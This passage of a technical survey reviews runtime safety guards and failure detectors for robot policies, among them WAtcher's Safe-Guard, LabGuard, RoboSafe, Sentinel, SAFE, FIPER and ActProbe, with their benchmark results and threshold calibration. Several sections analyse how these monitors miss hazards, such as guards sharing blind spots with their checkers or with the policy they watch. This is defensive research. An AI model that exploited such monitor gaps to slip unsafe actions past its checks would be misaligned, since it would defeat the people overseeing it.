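A scorer can be much faster. Hsieh and colleagues trained one with under a million parameters that reuses the policy's image features and picks the better of two chunks. It added 5.4% to the time per policy call. Success on a real arm rose from 67 to 101 of 150 trials. In simulation, it rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, which could be chance. Their method always chooses one of the two chunks, so it can't refuse to act.

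### WAtcher: a picture of what the chunk would do

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) guards a *world-action model*, a policy that generates images of the near future along with its actions. The model has a video network and a smaller action network that exchange information as they run.

The policy first proposes a chunk of 16 joint commands. In a second pass, the software holds those commands fixed while the video network generates one small frame per camera in two denoising steps, showing the predicted scene at the end of the chunk. Because the commands are fixed, two different chunks from the same state produce different frames.

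Safe-Guard, a separate network with 1.7 million parameters, then reads the current images, the predicted frames, the robot's state and all 16 commands. It gives a risk score to each command and another to the chunk as a whole, since a slow slip may not show in any single command. If the highest of these 17 scores reaches the threshold, the arm retreats towards the start of the last accepted chunk, in at most 16 small steps, and the policy proposes a new chunk from a fresh image.

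Prediction and scoring together take 32 ms, on top of 92 ms for the policy. An accepted chunk then runs for about a second in simulation without another check. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) addresses this with a verifier that compares the rest of the predicted future with new images while a chunk runs, and replans when they no longer match.

Safe-Guard's labels record physical events, so failing the task is not a hazard in itself. Shan and colleagues altered expert motions, for example by lowering the gripper's target into the table or loosening its grip in transit, then ran the altered motions and logged what happened. This produced about 25,000 labelled chunks, 7,392 of them risky. An unintended contact counts as a hazard if its force averages at least about 1.25 newtons within one 4 ms simulation step, so even a light brush counts. An object that drops more than 3 cm after leaving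 the gripper is also a hazard.

### Four hundred paired trials

The main test used four tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots: ranking blocks by size, handing over a block, hanging a mug and stacking two blocks. Each condition ran the same 400 randomised starts:

| Condition | Chunks rejected (%) | Trials with a hazard (%) | First hazard: contact / lost support (trials) | Task success (%) |
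| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | – | 27.0 | 52 / 56 | 78.5 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 7.1 | 15.3 | 21 / 40 | 79.8 |
| Safe-Guard, no predicted frames | 7.3 | 16.8 | 23 / 44 | 79.5 |
| Safe-Guard, frames not tied to the chunk | 7.2 | 14.8 | 20 / 39 | 80.0 |
| Safe-Guard | 7.2 | 10.8 | 15 / 28 | 81.3 |

Safe-Guard reduced the number of hazardous trials by 60% without a measurable loss in task success. Shan and colleagues don't report safe success, but their totals imply it was between 51.5% and 73.0% without a guard and at least 70.5% with Safe-Guard, so it very probably rose.

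Shan and colleagues used separate trials to set each monitor's threshold so that it rejected about as many chunks as Safe-Guard. Otherwise, a monitor could look safer because it stopped the arm more often, even if it rejected the wrong chunks. With similar rejection rates, any remaining difference in hazards depends on which chunks each monitor rejects. In a smaller test, rejecting chunks at random at Safe-Guard's rate lowered the share of hazardous trials from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard lowered it to 10.0%.

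Matching compares the monitors at only one rate, the one that Safe-Guard's threshold produced, and the gap could be different at another rate.

The main competing monitor is also a reconstruction. The original, from *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026), predicts half a second before the gripper closes whether a grasp will fail, and aborts if so. It wrongly aborted 4% to 25% of good grasps, depending on the task. Shan and colleagues changed its network, trained it on their hazard data and tuned it over 24 configurations. Safe-Guard left 43 hazardous trials and this version left 61, a borderline difference by a simple test that ignores the pairing of trials (p ≈ 0.06). Two further training runs of Safe-Guard left 46 and 47 hazardous trials, so its lead is less likely to be the result of one lucky run.

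The predicted frames help catch failures that a purely geometric check misses. In another run on the same starts, Shan and colleagues gave a collision checker the exact shapes of all objects and set it to reject 6.8% of chunks. It cut trials with a contact from 52 to 11, but trials with a loss of support only from 56 to 49, since geometry can show that an arm will hit a table but not that a grip is too loose.

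### The hazards that remain

In that same run, an earlier version of Safe-Guard left 39 hazardous trials. Shan and colleagues replayed them from saved states to find the cause of the first hazard in each:

| Cause | Safe-Guard | ContactGuard-style monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guard accepted the chunk that caused it | 22 | 44 |
| An earlier accepted chunk had set it up | 12 | 14 |
| It began during a retreat or stop | 2 | 1 |
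| Unclear | 3 | 3 |
| **All** | **39** | **62** |

Better detection could remove most of the first group, but not the second. If the robot leaves a block badly balanced and it topples two seconds later, the chunk that placed the block will have looked harmless throughout. In the smaller test, a hazard still occurred in 3.8% of the randomised trials even with a perfect detector of hazardous chunks.

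The replays also show that separate samples from the policy can repeat the same error. The 178 hazardous chunks it proposed came from only 105 trials, because it often proposed a similar chunk again after a retreat.

Most of Safe-Guard's rejections were unnecessary, with 520 false alarms and 146 correct rejections. It wrongly rejected only 5.3% of the safe chunks, but false alarms still outnumbered correct rejections because just 1.8% of the 9,936 proposed chunks were hazardous. In the smaller test, each false alarm caused a retreat that lasted 1.4 seconds on average. The same error rate would be much more disruptive on a robot that has to call a person after every rejection.

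### Unseen tasks and a real arm

Shan and colleagues repeated the paired test on four tasks that the policy had learned but Safe-Guard had not trained on, such as lifting a pot. Safe-Guard reduced the share of hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%, a 42% reduction. It caught 61.5% of the hazardous chunks, compared with 79.3% on the tasks it had trained on. With the ContactGuard-style monitor, 21.0% of trials were hazardous, and the difference from Safe-Guard could be due to chance.

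On 300 test questions about whether a chunk is hazardous, Safe-Guard averaged 94.2% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on hazardous and on safe chunks), while the best of ten general-purpose multimodal models reached 73.0% without examples. When GPT-6 Astra also received the predicted frames, the labelling rules and a few examples, it came within three points of Safe-Guard on unseen tasks, so much of Safe-Guard's lead comes from having trained on the tested tasks. With these inputs, the large models took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per answer, far too long to check every chunk before it runs.

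Shan and colleagues staged 60 runs on a real UR7e arm with a bottle in the way, a cup near the table's edge or a deliberately lowered approach. The guard reduced the number of runs with hazards from 43 to 6 and increased completed tasks from 18 to 44. It raised false alarms in 3 of 60 runs without a hazard. Training it required 258 extra examples from the real robot, each checked by a person. With the version trained only in simulation, hazards occurred in 25 runs.

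The predicted frames from the real cameras blur beyond about 0.3 seconds, but Safe-Guard uses the frame predicted for 1.07 seconds ahead. The predicted frames still seem to help, since hazards rose from 6 to 13 without them. But they come from the same video network that guides the policy, so if this network cannot predict a hazard, the policy may propose a chunk that causes it and Safe-Guard may accept that chunk.

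## LabGuard: laboratory rules compiled into action checks

Some hazards are not visible in the geometry of a scene or in a predicted image of the next second. For example, a robot can pour hydrochloric acid into bleach from an identical beaker without bumping or dropping anything, but the mixture releases chlorine gas. Laboratories handle such hazards with written rules for people to follow. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates these rules into checks on each action a robot's policy proposes.

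### From a sentence to a blocked pour

One of the rules is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the rule concerns hydrochloric acid. A language model turns the sentence into a record with six fields:

| Field | Value in this example | What it determines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint type | chemical incompatibility | which check to run |
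| Substances | HCl, NaClO | what to look for in the containers |
| Predicate | the receiving container holds nothing incompatible | the condition to test |
| Action scope | pour, transfer, mix | which actions trigger the check |
| Severity | high | the priority of the log entry |
| Response | block | what happens after a violation |

A *predicate* is a condition that is either true or false in a given state.

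A compiler then turns the record into a monitor. It doesn't write new code for each rule. The constraint type selects a ready-made check function from a library, and the other fields fill in its settings. For incompatible chemicals, the function looks up two substances *a* and *b* in a table:

$$\text{compat}(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b \notin \text{inc}(a) \text{ and } a \notin \text{inc}(b) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

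Here inc(*a*) is the list of substances that must not be mixed with *a*. LabGuard flags a pair if either substance appears on the other's list. It doesn't simulate reactions, so it treats a dangerous pair that is missing from both lists as compatible.

While the robot works, the software keeps a *live state*, which consists of the substance, volume, temperature and capacity of every registered container, along with the robot's position and motion. Suppose the policy starts to pour a beaker of hydrochloric acid into a beaker of bleach. Because the action is a pour, the monitor looks up the two substances, finds them incompatible and blocks the action. If the second beaker held water, the pour would go ahead and the software would update the beaker's contents for later checks. Another check compares the planned volume with the beaker's capacity to prevent an overflow.

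The language model runs only before the robot starts, so people can inspect every check beforehand, and the checks always give the same result for the same action in the same state.

### Action scope

The action scope determines which actions trigger a check. If the record for bleach listed only "mix", the monitor would stay inactive during a pour, even if every other field were correct. If the scope is too broad, the check runs on actions it was not meant for and may block harmless ones.

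A policy such as ACT outputs joint movements without an action label such as "pour", so the software has to get the label from somewhere else. In the LabGuard tests, each task has its own ACT model, so the task name could supply the label. A policy that does many tasks would need another source.

The translator is Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 812 examples, which they produced by paraphrasing 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, chemical references and experts. The full version also uses fixed text patterns to recognise chemical names.

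Yang and colleagues tested it on rules from a type of source they had excluded from training. It scored 79.4 out of 100 for action scope, on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous actions, but it reproduced the exact predicate in only 23.1% of cases. The second figure understates its accuracy, because equivalent predicates such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" count as different. They conclude that the scope and the substances provide much of the safety benefit. This is plausible for incompatible chemicals, where the ready-made function supplies the condition, but less so for a temperature limit, where a wrong number makes the check wrong.

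### Rules that do not compile

The compiler rejects a record if a field is missing, a chemical isn't in the registry, or the library has no suitable check function. This keeps faulty checks from running, but it also leaves the robot without that rule, because LabGuard blocks only what an active monitor forbids. A laboratory would have to review the rejected rules before each new procedure and decide whether the robot can do without them.

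A rule that compiles can also lose much of its meaning. Of the 203 rules, 62 are hazard statements from the chemical database PubChem, mostly about exposure, ventilation, protective equipment, waste and fire. They compile mainly into motion limits, heat checks and checks on the order of steps. A limit on the arm's speed may reduce splashing, but it doesn't check that the fume hood is on.

### A hundred scripted scenarios

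Yang and colleagues first tested the monitors on scripted sequences of states, without a policy in control. They used 70 unsafe scenarios, ten for each of seven kinds of hazard, such as incompatible mixing, overheating, unsuitable containers and steps in the wrong order. Another 30 looked similar but were safe.

| Monitors compiled from | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
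| No guard | 7 | 1 |
| Keyword matching | 34 | 9 |
| Learned translator | 41 | 7 |
| Correct labels | 54 | 4 |

With correct labels, the monitors caught every scenario that the rule format covers. Of the 29 scenarios the translator missed, 16 went undetected in every version because the library lacks the kinds of check they need, such as tracking the heat released by a reaction. Someone would have to write new check functions to catch these. The other 13 misses came from translation errors, so a better language model could recover at most those 13.

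If all the false alarms came from the 30 safe scenarios, the learned version stopped 23% of those scenarios and the version with correct labels stopped 13%. So some of the checks are too strict even when the translation is perfect.

The first row is odd, since a set-up without a guard cannot raise an alarm. The scoring must count some outcomes that no compiled monitor produced, so the guard itself may account for fewer than 41 catches.

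The test also seems insensitive to translation errors. When the translator had trained on every kind of source, its predicates scored 87.5 for word overlap with the correct ones, and it caught 58.6% of unsafe scenarios. When one kind of source was left out of training, the overlap score fell to 20.4 and the score for action scope fell from 93.8 to 76.5, but the translator still caught 58.2%. Exact predicates may matter little, but that wouldn't explain why the errors in action scope also had almost no effect.

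### A fall in unsafe events that compares two translators

The abstract reports that LabGuard reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation". Both figures come from simulated runs with compiled monitors. Unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes when Qwen3-8B translated the rules without fine-tuning, and in 23.8% with the full translator. The results table has no row for an unguarded robot, so the reduction doesn't show the effect of adding a guard.

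Translation quality mattered in these runs. Keyword matching, the simplest method, gave 34.2%. The untrained language model did worse, and the full translator did about ten points better. Each figure is an average over four tests, each leaving out one kind of source, with a standard deviation of six to nine points.

### Fourteen tasks with ACT

The closed-loop test ran in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. Yang and colleagues trained ACT on about 50 scripted demonstrations for each of 14 tasks, then ran each task with and without the guard, using three random seeds with ten episodes each. These are some of the results:

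| Task | Task success, without → with guard (%) | Steps changed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up an object | 94.3 → 95.0 | 0.12 |
| Pour | 50.0 → 56.7 | 0.31 |
| Heat a liquid | 33.3 → 46.7 | 0.29 |
| Transport a beaker | 71.7 → 78.3 | 0.24 |
| Clean a beaker | 8.3 → 15.0 | 0.42 |

Task success rose in all 14 tasks, from 68.0% to 72.4% on average, and the intervention rate never exceeded 0.5%. There is no sign that the guard lowered task success. The gain on any single task could be chance, since even the large one for heating a liquid amounts to four more successes in 30 runs, but a rise in all 14 is less likely to be chance. The sample size is uncertain because an appendix gives 30 episodes per seed instead of ten, and neither number can produce a reported rate of 8.3%.

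An intervention rate of 0.3% doesn't show whether the guard made the robot safer. If an episode lasts about 500 steps, as in the pouring test below, the guard changed only one or two of them. A precise guard would have a rate this low if the policy rarely did anything dangerous, but a guard that missed most dangers could have the same rate.

Counting violations without the guard would help tell these apart, but in this test the guard itself logs the violations, so there is no count for the unguarded policy. When on, the guard logged 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode, some of which may be actions it then blocked. Yang and colleagues say the test was meant to show that the monitors work with a learned policy without lowering task success, and the results support that.

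### A pouring task designed to go wrong

Another test used a weak policy and a pouring task set up to provoke unsafe behavior, again with three seeds of ten episodes. Yang and colleagues ran each part of the guard alone and then all of them together:

| Active modules | Task success (%) | Steps changed (%) | Violations per episode | Collisions per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | – | 2.8 | 1.9 |
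| Planning or semantic checks, each alone | 10–20 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.5–2.1 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Action filter alone | 30 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Risk scoring alone | 10 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All | 40 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The full guard raised the number of successful pours from 3 in 30 runs to 12 in 30, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.015 by Fisher's exact test). Even with the full guard, the robot failed in 60% of runs.

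The action filter, which uses no knowledge of chemistry, accounts for the largest share of the reduction in violations. It keeps the arm inside a fixed workspace, steers the joints away from their limits and caps their speed. It uses barrier-style margins but solves no quadratic program, and Yang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for it. On its own, the filter removed 1.9 of the 2.8 violations per episode, while all the modules together removed 2.2. The semantic checks, which apply the rules about substances, volumes and temperatures, removed fewer. The test is therefore stronger evidence that simple motion limits help a weak policy than that translating laboratory rules into checks does.

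The modules also remove many of the same violations. Their separate reductions add up to 4.2 violations per episode, nearly twice the reduction from using them together.

### Guards that grade themselves

The pouring test has a violation count for the unguarded policy. Yang and colleagues recorded every run and scored it afterwards with an offline checker, which they call independent of the guard. The checker treats guarded and unguarded runs alike, but according to their appendix, it uses the same compiled monitors as the guard.

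The guard and the checker use the same monitors, so they miss the same hazards. If a dangerous pair of chemicals is missing from the table, the guard allows the pour and the checker doesn't count it. In the scripted test, such a count would have left out the 16 hazards that no monitor covers. The PACS experiment had the same weakness because it scored the condition that the guard enforced.

A stronger test would score outcomes that the guard doesn't define, such as the volume spilled on the bench or a chemist's judgment of the recording. The collision count comes closer because it doesn't depend on the laboratory rules. It fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per episode, so the guarded arm probably did behave more safely.

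### Knowing what is in the beaker

In the simulator, LabGuard always has access to the true contents of each container. On a real bench, two clear liquids can look the same on camera, so people would have to register every container and keep the register correct. If half of a 50 mL pour spills and the software still records the planned transfer, every later check will use the wrong volume. Yang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and write that the results do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

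Cameras might supply part of the live state. Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) built the LABSHIELD benchmark to test how well multimodal language models recognise hazards in laboratory scenes from several views. They think researchers have not yet defined or evaluated the safety awareness of such systems well enough.

The problem is easier when the software creates the state it checks. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a physical laboratory in which an AI agent requests experiments and software checks each request. The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 calls, for instance because a sample was already queued or the instrument's 20-run queue was full. The software can look up these facts in its own records, and none of the 12 decisions required it to identify a liquid.

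### RoboSafe: predicates written for each action

LabGuard needs a written rule for every hazard. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guard that generates its own predicates while the robot works. The guard protects *embodied agents*, in which a vision-language model plans a task as a series of high-level actions such as "turn on the microwave". That action is dangerous if the microwave contains a fork instead of food.

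Before each action, a second vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the visible objects and their properties, such as sharpness. The software retrieves the three most similar earlier situations from its memory, and the model uses them to write conditions in Python. One condition is that the robot must not be holding a knife, fork or hammer. The Python interpreter evaluates the conditions, and the guard blocks the action if any of them indicates a risk.

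A second set of predicates covers hazards that develop over time. There are three types:

- **Prerequisite:** one action must come before another, such as taking the fork out before turning on the microwave.
- **Obligation:** an action must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on.
- **Adjacency:** an action must follow immediately.

If the robot violates one of these, the guard inserts the missing action into the plan and then lets the agent continue.

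The main test used three agents based on GPT-4o in a simulated household. Two of the guards in the comparison were ThinkSafe, which asks a model whether each action is harmful, and AgentSpec, which applies rules written by people. These are averages over the three agents:

| Guard | Unsafe instructions refused for the right reason (%) | Unsafe instructions carried out (%) | Safe tasks completed (%) |
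| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.3 | 84.1 | 96.2 |
| AgentSpec | 25.3 | 66.2 | 91.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 86.7 | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| RoboSafe | 89.9 | 4.8 | 89.0 |

ThinkSafe prevented nearly as many unsafe actions as RoboSafe but also made the agents fail three-quarters of the safe tasks. AgentSpec interfered little with safe tasks but missed most of the dangers. RoboSafe blocked most of the unsafe instructions and lowered success on safe tasks by only about seven points.

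RoboSafe did less well on long tasks with hazards that develop over time. The share of safe plans rose from 10.0% to 36.7%, and the share of tasks that the agents planned and carried out safely rose from 8.0% to 32.0%. The only real-hardware evidence is two demonstrations on a small arm, in which the guard stopped the robot from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure lying below.

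Writing predicates for each situation covers hazards that nobody listed in advance, but it also means nobody can review the checks beforehand. The interpreter evaluates a condition reliably, but the condition may be wrong, or the model may have missed the fork.

The systems also differ in speed. The reported time for checking and executing an action rises from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. That is very little for a call to a large vision-language model, so the figure probably covers running the Python code but not writing it. High-level actions last long enough to allow some delay, whereas LabGuard checks every control step.

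The two guards also work at different levels. RoboSafe can block an agent from pouring water on a laptop, but it doesn't check the joint movements of a permitted pour. A robot could use both kinds of guard.

### The case for separate guard modules

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for combining guards in this way. It is a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and presents no experiments. They want two gates between the policy and the motors. A *decision gate* rejects plans that are inappropriate in context, and an *action gate* limits the motion itself.

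They argue that neither gate can replace the other, because a collision filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a model that can interpret the situation is too slow to prevent a collision. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) offers one candidate for the first gate, a separate model that judges an image together with a proposed action.

Kim, Chen and colleagues also want the guard to be separate from the policy, with no shared parameters or training objectives and as little shared data as possible. Engineers could then test and update the guard without retraining the policy. If safety depends on training alone, nothing stops a bad action when the training fails.

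Two strict gates can still cause more task failures than either would alone. In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. They propose passing the hazard to the action gate as a larger keep-out distance, such as 1.0 m instead of 0.3 m, so that the robot can put the pan down farther from the child. The decision gate would intervene only if the action gate could not keep that distance.

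Some researchers would rather build safety into the policy through training. Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that this improves typical behavior but argue that it can't replace a final check. In *SafeDojo*, however, adding AEGIS to a policy trained on collision-free demonstrations lowered its rate of safe successes. A separate guard may be necessary as a final check and still make a well-trained policy worse at its task.

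The most serious objection, which Kim, Chen and colleagues raise themselves, is that the guard may not be independent of the policy. If the guard is also a large pretrained model, it may have learned from much of the same data and make the same mistakes. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 5% of episodes and a guard misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through in 0.5% of episodes. If shared errors make the guard miss half of the dangerous actions that this policy proposes, one gets through in 2.5% of episodes. Testing the guard on hazards from other sources would not reveal this higher miss rate.

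Kim, Chen and colleagues call for ways to measure this dependence but do not offer one. RoboSafe's tests paired a guard from Google with agents built on an OpenAI model, but separate companies may still train on similar data. LabGuard's lookup table avoids this problem at run time because it shares no training data with ACT, but it can block only the combinations that someone has entered.

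## Detectors that warn of task failure: from Sentinel to ActProbe

A failure detector estimates whether the policy will complete its task, while a collision barrier or a laboratory rule concerns harm. Harm and task failure can each occur without the other. The SafeStage robot that makes a bottle fall still completes its task, so a detector trained on task outcomes should not raise an alarm. It should raise one when an arm stops in front of a drawer until time runs out, even though nothing is broken.

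These detectors are monitors, so a person or another program has to act on their alarms. Most failure detectors collect evidence over the course of a run, but Pre-VLA and WAtcher judge a single chunk before the robot executes it.

### Sentinel: erratic or stuck

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) present Sentinel, a failure detector for diffusion policies. They distinguish erratic failures, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, from progression failures, in which it sticks to a plan that doesn't work, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place.

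Sentinel detects erratic failures by comparing consecutive action chunks where they overlap. Suppose a policy outputs 16 actions and the robot runs eight before the next call. The last eight actions of one chunk then cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. Two chunks can differ harmlessly if the policy has learned two ways around an obstacle, so Sentinel samples a batch of chunks at each call and measures the statistical distance between consecutive batches over the overlap. This part of Sentinel, called STAC, adds up the distances during a run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

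For progression failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, along with the task and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia and colleagues accept because a stuck robot is rarely urgent. When the model received a single image instead of the video in a box-closing task, it classified every run as a failure.

In tests where most failures were of the progression kind, STAC alone caught 44% of them. Using both parts raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by seven points. In a chair-pushing task on a real robot, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

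### SAFE: the policy's own features

Sampling a batch of chunks at every call takes a lot of compute with a large VLA. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead uses features from the policy's last layer, which the policy computes anyway. In a plot of these features for one VLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one run, the features moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot halfway through.

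SAFE is a small network that turns the features into a failure score. The SAFE-MLP version scores each step separately and adds up the results, while the SAFE-LSTM version carries a memory from step to step. Both learn from successful and failed runs of several tasks.

The usual measure for such a score is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. On tasks the detector had not trained on, the two versions averaged 77% and 78% over four combinations of policy and benchmark. The best competing method, which compares features with those of recorded runs, averaged 74%.

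SAFE's training labels cover whole runs, so every step of a failed run counts as failing, including the steps after the pot has dropped. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches a detector to recognize failed runs rather than runs that are about to fail. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the steps before the failure.

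### FIPER: unfamiliar and undecided

A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. In the box-closing task, Agia and colleagues changed the box's dimensions beyond those in the training data, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors measured only how unfamiliar the images were, and they raised an alarm in every successful run. STAC raised one in about 7% of them.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore require two signs of trouble before their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm. One is a series of unfamiliar observations. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, using only observations from successful runs. The copying error is larger on unfamiliar observations, so it serves as a novelty score.

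The other sign is an undecided policy. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks and computes the entropy of the actions, which is low when the samples form a few tight groups. Suppose ten samples split evenly between passing 10 cm to the left of a glass and 10 cm to the right. Their variance is large, but the entropy is only ln 2, or 0.69, because there are two equal groups. If they instead fall in ten different places within 5 cm of the glass, the variance is smaller and the entropy rises to ln 10, or 2.30. The second policy is the undecided one, so entropy is the better warning sign here.

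Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its parts does, and FIPER only if both do. If each part has a false-alarm rate of 5%, Sentinel's combined rate can reach 10%, while FIPER's can't exceed 5%. But because both parts must raise an alarm, FIPER misses confident mistakes by the policy in unfamiliar scenes.

### ActProbe: two numbers per chunk

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, dropped the images, the internal features and the repeated sampling. Their detector computes two numbers from the chunks that the policy outputs anyway. The first is the disagreement between successive chunks:

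$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\big\| a_{t+i\,|\,t-s} - a_{t+i\,|\,t}\big\|^2$$

*H* is the length of a chunk, *s* is the number of actions the robot runs before calling the policy again, and *D* is the number of values in each action. The term *a*ₜ₊ᵢ|ₜ₋ₛ is the action that the policy predicted at time *t* − *s* for time *t* + *i*. The second number is the size of the current chunk, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values.

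Take chunks of four actions, of which the robot runs two. Each action is a displacement in centimetres, forward and sideways:

| Action | First chunk | Second chunk | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 0) | – | – |
| 2 | (2, 0) | – | – |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 5 | – | (1, 3) | – |
| 6 | – | (1, 3) | – |

The disagreement is 20 / (2 × 2) = 5, but it would be zero if the second chunk had matched the plan. The size rises from √16 = 4 to √40 ≈ 6.3 because the policy has switched to a larger, sideways motion.

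Consecutive action chunks can be compared only where they overlap. A robot that runs all ten actions of a ten-action chunk, as in Agarwal's tests, leaves no overlap, so it would need a policy that predicts further ahead. For policies that output one action at a time, ActProbe compares each action with the previous one.

A network with about 24,000 parameters computes a failure probability from the two numbers, the elapsed time, and a numerical encoding of the task description. Elapsed time alone can indicate failure because failed runs tend to last longer. The network has a memory for detecting slow drift and a direct connection for detecting sudden jumps. Each call takes about 3 ms.

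On coffee-making tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, AUROC was 82% with the correct task description, 63% with none and 40% with one from an unrelated task. So the two numbers mean different things in different tasks, and an operator who gives the detector the wrong instruction may get worse warnings than with no instruction.

### Setting the threshold

A failure score needs a threshold, and most of these detectors set theirs by conformal prediction, as UNISafe does. ActProbe's version is the simplest. With a false-alarm target of 5%, it works like this:

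1. Collect 50 successful runs that the detector did not train on.
2. For each run, write down the highest score it reached.
3. Sort these 50 peaks from smallest to largest.
4. Compute ⌈(50 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49, and use the 49th smallest peak as the threshold.

If nothing distinguishes a new successful run from the other 50, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The peak exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. With the 48th smallest peak as the threshold, the bound would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which exceeds the target.

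Setting a threshold with a 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 successful runs. Agia and colleagues had only ten for their chair test, so even a threshold at the highest of the ten peak scores allows a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or about 9%.

SAFE and FIPER use a threshold that changes during the run, since scores often start low and grow. That requires runs of similar length.

The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new run in among the calibration runs does not change how likely the whole set is. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. A new task, a moved camera or a retrained policy breaks it, and a guard's interventions can break it too.

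Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated thresholds on peak scores in 14 experiments. The false-alarm rate stayed within the target in 57% to 71% of the experiments on familiar tasks, depending on the target, and in at most 21% on new ones. Even on familiar tasks, it is normal for some experiments to exceed the target, because the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low.

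The guarantee does not bound missed failures. To bound them, Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate on failed runs. Their procedure returns no threshold when none meets both targets, which happened in four to seven of the 14 experiments.

### ActProbe against SAFE

Huang, Li and colleagues compared the detectors early in the run, using only scores from its first quarter. These are the AUROC figures for tasks that the detectors had not trained on. The column for disagreement alone uses a version of STAC that needs only one chunk per call:

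| Policy and benchmark | Disagreement alone (%) | SAFE-MLP (%) | ActProbe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, LIBERO | 65.2 | 58.9 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | – | 67.9 | 73.8 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 73.8 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 66.0 | 71.0 | 73.8 |

ActProbe leads SAFE-MLP by nine points on average. On familiar tasks the lead is only about one point (77.3% against 76.2%), so most of the advantage is in transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues explain that internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behavior, so a small network trained on them learns the scenes. In the first column, plain disagreement, which uses no trained network, beats SAFE-MLP in two of three cases, which supports this explanation.

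The real-robot test is much less encouraging. Huang, Li and colleagues recorded 24 runs of a humanoid picking up a pear or a milk carton, and counted a detector as correct if it raised an alarm in a failed run or stayed silent in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 runs, SAFE-MLP in five and the disagreement score in one, while random guessing would average 12. The thresholds came from a simulated arm of a different type, so exchangeability did not hold.

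An independent test by Podolinsky and colleagues reversed the ranking. They had a vision-language model mark when each failure began, and counted an alarm only if it came by then. They then averaged the share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector with random scores would reach 20% at most. Across their five simulated settings with unseen tasks, this measure averages 21% for ActProbe, 40% for SAFE-LSTM and 44% for VLA-TuG.

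The two tests use different policies, tasks and definitions of "early", and in each, the detector proposed by the paper running the test did better on average. ActProbe may distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed even if its score doesn't peak before the mistake. It is well established that ActProbe needs little compute, but not that it outperforms SAFE.

### VLA-FAIL: accuracy and timing in one number

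An accurate alarm is of little use if it comes when the cup is already on the floor. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, therefore propose a measure that covers both. For a failed run *e* and a threshold τ, the penalised detection time is

$$\text{PDT}_e(\tau) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if the first alarm comes at time } t \\ 1 & \text{if there is no alarm} \end{cases}$$

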